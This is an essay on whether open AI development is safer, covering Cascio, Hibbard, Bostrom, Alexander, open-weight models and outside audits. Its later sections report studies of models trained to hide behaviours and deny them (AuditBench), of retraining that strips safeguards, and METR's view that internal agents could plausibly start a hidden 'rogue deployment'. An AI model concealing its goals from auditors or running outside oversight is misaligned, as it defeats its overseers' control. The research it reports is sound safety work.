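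Hibbard knew that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design. He answered that benign and competent people must outcompete them, and that the good machines should then restrain the bad ones. He thought there would be time for this, because progress up to human level would be gradual and years or decades might pass before any intelligence explosion. He also expected democratic governments to win the race because they had greater resources. Private companies have led the field since then, so at least this part of the forecast looks weak. Hibbard also says little about why the better-intentioned side should stay ahead when both sides have the same design.

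His reply to the comparison with nuclear weapons is better. An elite that controls nuclear secrets has good reason not to use the weapons, because using them destroys wealth and the elite's legitimacy. An elite that controls a superintelligent machine would gain power by using it selfishly. Secrecy therefore makes selfish use a greater risk with AI than with bombs.

Hibbard cited his own software as evidence that openness works. He had released Vis5D, a three-dimensional visualisation system, as open source in 1989, and none of his fears about doing so came true. He admitted that this was anecdotal. Visualisation software is also of very little use to a malicious person.

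### OpenCog and a human alternative to extrapolation

Goertzel co-founded OpenCog in 2008 and later joined Hibbard in an article and petition for transparent AI. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee a good outcome, but in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* they used OpenCog to illustrate how developers might improve the odds. Their proposals included giving the machine stable goals and teaching it ethics in stages, much as people teach a child. They wanted early self-improvement to go slowly, with many people involved. They also proposed a community of machines able to correct a member that went wrong, and advised building advanced AI sooner rather than later, before careless developers had the equipment to rush ahead.

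Goertzel and Pitt preferred open development, but they called this an intuition and acknowledged arguments on the other side. They argued that outsiders find flaws a closed team misses, and that a secret project could also be misused if its leaders became corrupt, an outside force seized it or a member defected. They accepted that terrorists might copy an open project for destructive ends. Terrorist groups had so far made little use of dangerous public knowledge, apparently because their recruits tend to lack advanced engineering skills, but Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they could not measure how much protection this gave. Cascio had been much more confident that openness favours the defenders.

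They also offered an alternative to Yudkowsky's extrapolation. They agreed that humanity's shared values should guide the machine, but they wanted people to work those values out together, with software only helping. Their "coherent blended volition" is a new position in which each side recognises enough of what matters to it, rather than an average of everyone's opinions. They modelled this on the work of Adam Kahane, who brought opponents together in South Africa to explore possible futures in detail as apartheid was ending.

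This is a form of scenario planning, Cascio's own profession, and it comes closer to a method for wide participation than anything in his talk. But it is difficult to scale. Goertzel and Pitt saw that social media sorted people into like-minded groups and rewarded very short messages. They hoped for better online tools, perhaps with an AI moderator, but whoever built the moderator would influence the result.

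OpenCog was far from testing any of this. Its agents in virtual worlds pursued simple goals, such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. The developers had not yet chosen the agents' social goals specifically to promote friendliness.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Researchers have since put a narrower version of Cascio's idea into practice. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had members of the public help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. According to *C3AI* (2025), Huang's team collected suggested rules through a voting system, selected some based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and then trained and tested a model on them. Four of the researchers, including Huang and Siddarth, turned the public's input into the constitution, so the model's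 principles still depended partly on a few people's judgement.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public's model performed as well as or better than the one trained on AI company Anthropic's constitution. It also cautions that the process is a kind of majority rule, much as the KurzweilAI readers had feared. *C3AI* adds that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow any particular principle.

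OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It found that people largely agreed with the document and changed parts of it where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80% and says the participants came from more than 50 countries.

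However, OpenAI set the questions. In a follow-up, it explained that it had used artificial prompts based on parts of the Model Spec that it considered open to different values. Participants rated criteria for good answers from 0 to 10, using a minus sign for things to avoid. They could also write their own criteria, but other participants never saw these. Goertzel and Pitt had wanted people to persuade one another, but participants could only register their opinions.

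Work of this kind continues. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. For *Beyond Preferences* (2026), researchers recruited 101 people to judge constitutions generated by two algorithms, and asked 51 of them which constitution they preferred for themselves and, separately, which should govern AI behaviour for the US population. The distinction is useful because someone may like a rule without wanting to impose it on others. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system that takes people from reading a particular AI bill to publishing a proposed revision, and cites earlier warnings about superficial or extractive participation.

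OpenAI's survey gives people some of what Cascio called open access, but not the software, and the company still decides which changes to adopt. OpenAI also asks for their views after it has built its models and drafted the rules, whereas Cascio insisted that participation begin early.

### Cascio's later criticism

Cascio was still arguing with the singularity movement five years after the summit. Danaylov had planned to interview him about many subjects, but most of the interview, *Jamais Cascio on the Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), was about the singularity. Cascio was especially upset by the lack of human agency in talk about the singularity and the assumption that machines would be perfect. He also complained that people who create new technology rarely consider its ethical and political implications.

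The first two complaints go back to Cascio's rejection of talk of inevitability in "Open the Future" and his summit argument about biased software. In the interview he also defended biology and irrationality, and adapted a line often attributed to the anarchist Emma Goldman: "if I can't dance, I don't want to be a part of the singularity".

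## Does open development make a dangerous technology safer?

Cascio claimed that spreading knowledge about a dangerous technology helps defenders more than attackers. This depends partly on how many people read a design. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw. If p is one reader's chance, the chance that at least one of N readers finds the flaw is 1 − (1 − p)^N. That is about 1% for ten readers and 99.3% for 5,000.

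The same formula gives the chance that at least one reader misuses the design. If each reader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, the probability is about 5% for 5,000 readers and more than 99.99% for a million. Cascio hoped for millions of collaborators, and among that many, somebody will almost certainly find the flaw and somebody will almost certainly misuse the design. The outcome then depends on whether defenders can repair the flaw before an attacker exploits it. If the repair takes four days, the flaw does little harm when the first attacker needs a week, but it may do a great deal when the attacker needs only a day.

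The formula also overestimates how much public review would find, because real readers are not independent. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so 5,000 of them may find little more than 50 would.

### Digital security and SARS

At the summit, Cascio said his claim was "not simply speculation". According to IEET's text of the talk, he cited two precedents, digital security and the response to SARS.

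Cryptographers publish their designs so that others can attack them, and HAWK is a good recent test of this practice. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that data are authentic, which an international team designed to withstand quantum computers. The team submitted it to a public competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where it survived two years and two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

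The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical lattice HAWK is built on. Researchers had already proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had not shown whether anyone could find one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers intended.

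Open review worked here in one respect, since an outsider found the weakness before anyone had deployed the scheme. But experts had studied the scheme for two years without finding it. In the illustration's terms, one reader with a much higher p did more than many readers with a low p. The weakness was also unusually easy to repair, because no software in use depended on HAWK.

That is not true of most software. Anthropic reports that language models now find so many bugs that people struggle to check and fix them all. Checking can be slow even for specialists in AI. Mythos took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. If attackers can use a flaw before defenders have confirmed it, Cascio's condition is not met.

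Digital security is also less open than Cascio suggested. Even when a design is public, security researchers commonly keep a new flaw secret for a while so that somebody can fix it. Anthropic, for example, told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it at the end of July.

SARS gives Cascio some support. Chinese officials withheld information early in the outbreak, which made it harder to contain. Laboratories in several countries then shared their results through the World Health Organization and identified the virus within about a month. Health workers stopped the outbreak mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. But the outbreak is little evidence of how openness works against an intelligent opponent, who could read the shared research and adapt to it. Most of the sharing that mattered was also between professionals.

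### Cascio's own doubts

Cascio was less confident when he wrote about nanotechnology. He was director of impacts analysis at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to ScienceBlog's *Scenario series depicts nanotech revolution*, the center brought together more than 50 people in 2007 to write eight scenarios about molecular manufacturing, the building of products molecule by molecule.

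He also wrote four policy scenarios of his own for the center. Each combined either central or distributed rule-making with either a precautionary attitude to the technology or a "proactionary" one, which favours going ahead. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology* quotes his account of the two distributed scenarios. He called the proactionary one "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse". Wide access might let more people recognise and respond to accidents and threats, or it might let a single angry person cause destruction without warning.

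Cascio leaned toward optimism, but he admitted that "we wouldn't last long" if people widely knew how to make a device that could blow up the planet. His argument therefore works only for technologies whose worst misuse would leave enough people alive, and enough time, to respond. He thought advanced nanotechnology, as some people described it, came close to that limit.

He also made a better argument against secrecy than any in the summit talk. A secret project may leak, and the people who try hardest to get the leaked material may be those who want to do harm, while potential defenders are less likely to see it. A badly kept secret can therefore bring the dangers of openness without its benefits. How much this matters depends on how likely a secret project is to leak, which he did not estimate.

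In the other distributed scenario, people have wide access to the technology but use it cautiously, starting with efforts to reduce poverty, hunger and global warming. Anyone who tries to seize power faces a public that understands the same tools. Cascio thought this was the least likely of the four scenarios.

### How fast would machines improve?

OpenAI revived the argument in December 2015, when it began as a nonprofit that planned to make its work available to everyone. When asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", its co-chair Sam Altman answered that most humans are good and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. Cascio had made a similar argument in 2007 about millions of informed defenders.

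The blogger Scott Alexander thought open development could be a fatal mistake. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined intellectual and financial elites in the 1920s who feared that one country might monopolise atomic weapons. Their physicists find a way to build a bomb from the parts of a Model T car, but a small error in construction destroys a hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, the elites send the instructions to every household, and the world is destroyed within a week.

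Alexander was more worried about a "Dr. Amoral", who simply wants to finish first, than about a malicious "Dr. Evil". In his scenario, Dr. Good discovers how to build a very powerful AI but waits to switch it on until she has tested it. If she has published her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on before she does, so the amount of testing depends on the most careless person with the necessary equipment.

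Alexander's argument depends on the assumptions that a powerful AI would be hard to control without long preparation and that there would be a "hard takeoff", in which machines go very quickly from well below human ability to far above it. His example was a program that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Defenders would not have time to study the program, agree on a response and carry it out. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made much more sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control.

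In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bill Hibbard, who had made the case for open source AI in 2008, mostly disputed how quickly AI could improve. He expected the first human-level system to need computing power that only a few institutions had. Whoever built it would already be using their computers fairly efficiently, so neither resources nor efficiency could suddenly multiply. Machines would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time. Hibbard also noted that larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron as well as more neurons, so an artificial brain of that kind might be hard to enlarge quickly.

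Hibbard agreed that open source might help Dr. Amoral, but he thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to find and stop secret projects, provided the public demanded it. This argument supports Cascio's position but is in tension with his reasoning. Cascio had argued that bans drive work underground, whereas Hibbard needed governments to enforce something close to a ban on large secret projects.

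Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. His example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. The example is useful but does not quite prove his point, because researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, without first seeing the code.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted the logic of Alexander's objection. In a message that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it came closer to building AI, but he thought sharing was the right strategy until then "for recruitment purposes". By "open" he meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, a much weaker standard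 than Cascio's.

### Bostrom's separate kinds of openness

A developer can be open about some parts of its work and secret about others, a distinction missing from the argument so far. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also discussed which parts of AI research should be open and which closed.

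Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought nearly any increase in openness would probably be good in the short term, because useful software would spread faster. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in the long term too. He was much more worried about publishing source code and science, because it would narrow the gap between competitors.

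His main concern was that developers would lose the option to pause. Suppose the leading developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. A developer with a two-year lead can wait that long and still be ahead. If everyone has the same code, a developer who stops may lose the lead to somebody less careful. So may a developer who adopts a safety measure that makes its machine much slower.

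Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, as Altman hoped. Developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw, and these could all fail together. He also raised the possibility that some technologies inherently favour attack over defence. A microbe that devastates the natural environment might be cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. In that case, each additional person with access to the technology makes a disaster more likely.

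Openness could even help a small group win. Bostrom gave a simple model in which building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher has the same chance per year of finding each one. With invented numbers, suppose a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding a given idea in the time available, and a team of 100 has a 63% chance. If the project needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 250,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If others have already published two of the three, the team is only 63 times as likely. This matters if AI progress is limited by ideas. If it is limited by computing power, openness favours whoever can pay for the computers.

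Bostrom's best argument for openness supports Cascio. Openness lets outsiders help make a system both safer and more powerful, but their criticism should improve safety more than performance. Developers can more easily fool themselves about safety, because poor performance soon becomes obvious and a safety flaw may not. Bostrom added that most groups will think themselves exceptionally careful whether or not they are, a warning that applies to any Dr. Good.

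### What happens when a developer publishes a model?

A modern AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these numbers, with or without the training data and code. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and retrain the model.

Cascio's analogy to open source software is weaker for open-weight models. Users install a volunteer's repair to a web browser because it protects them. If a developer learns that an open-weight model gives dangerous help, it can publish a safer version, but nobody can roll back all the copies of the old one, as the 2025 International AI Safety Report points out, and people who want the dangerous help will keep theirs.

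A little retraining also removes most safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing methods for making models resist tampering consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training. They tried leaving the dangerous knowledge out from the beginning, so they removed documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their stronger filter removed between 8% and 10% of the training documents. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

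O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by training them on the missing subject. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. But the models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard largely prevented that, though no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and not whether anyone could make a weapon.

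The method is a compromise between Cascio's position and Joy's, since the developer publishes the model but without one part of its knowledge. It suits facts that few legitimate users need. It would be much harder to apply to hacking, because people who repair software need most of the same skills as people who attack it.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones and says the gap has been stable for several years. O'Brien and colleagues put it at six to twelve months in 2025. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, and more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed a letter in favour of open weights.

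Alexander is now neutral. He says that in 2015 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading developer. But progress turned out to need enormous computing power, so Hibbard was right that most people can use an open model without being able to build a better one. Alexander also thinks that if companies learn to control their closed models, those models will have six months to warn people about dangerous open ones and prepare a defence.

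This argument for tolerating open weights is almost the reverse of Cascio's, because the defenders' advantage comes from holding better technology that they have not published. That advantage is also small, since the six-month pause Bostrom imagines would erase it.

Alexander expects criminals to do serious damage with open models and governments to ban such models afterwards. He thinks waiting for this is acceptable because attacks should get worse gradually and the first ones will alarm people. He acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare that there might be no small one before a very large one. A later ban would also leave existing copies in circulation, though it could stop people from publishing stronger models.

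### Inspection without publication

Cascio wanted outsiders to examine machines for biases that their makers could not see. Researchers can test how much access outsiders need to do this. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with white-box access has the weights, the training data and the details of how the developer trained the model, while one with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

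In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each version with each set of tools.

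The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied passages, which the model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal workings did worse than the best tool. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but hardly at all with models that had learned it from examples. One tool, meant to push a model toward honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

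So with current tools, seeing inside a model may help an auditor less than knowing how to question it. A company could let auditors use the best of these tools without publishing anything. But the researchers could run the experiment because Meta had published the weights of the model they started from, and they released their own models for others to study. Their investigator also knew there was something to find, whereas Cascio worried about assumptions so ordinary that nobody would think to look for them.

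METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has inspected companies on a larger scale. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access it had to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The public learned about this risk from the report without being given the models.

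METR later studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. This is a tiny number of people by Cascio's standards, but they saw far more than the public could.

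METR's reviewers were also free to disagree with Anthropic, their host. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

Other people cannot fully check that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it listed in general terms what it had to leave out. Readers must trust METR for the rest, and METR saw the evidence only because Anthropic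 gave it access.

The missing evidence matters to the dispute between Alexander and Hibbard. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny reports that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Doubling the pace is far from Alexander's leap from cow to superhuman in a month, but this kind of feedback, with AI speeding up AI development, could make a takeoff faster. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence needed to judge that speed because it thought publication would help its rivals go faster too.
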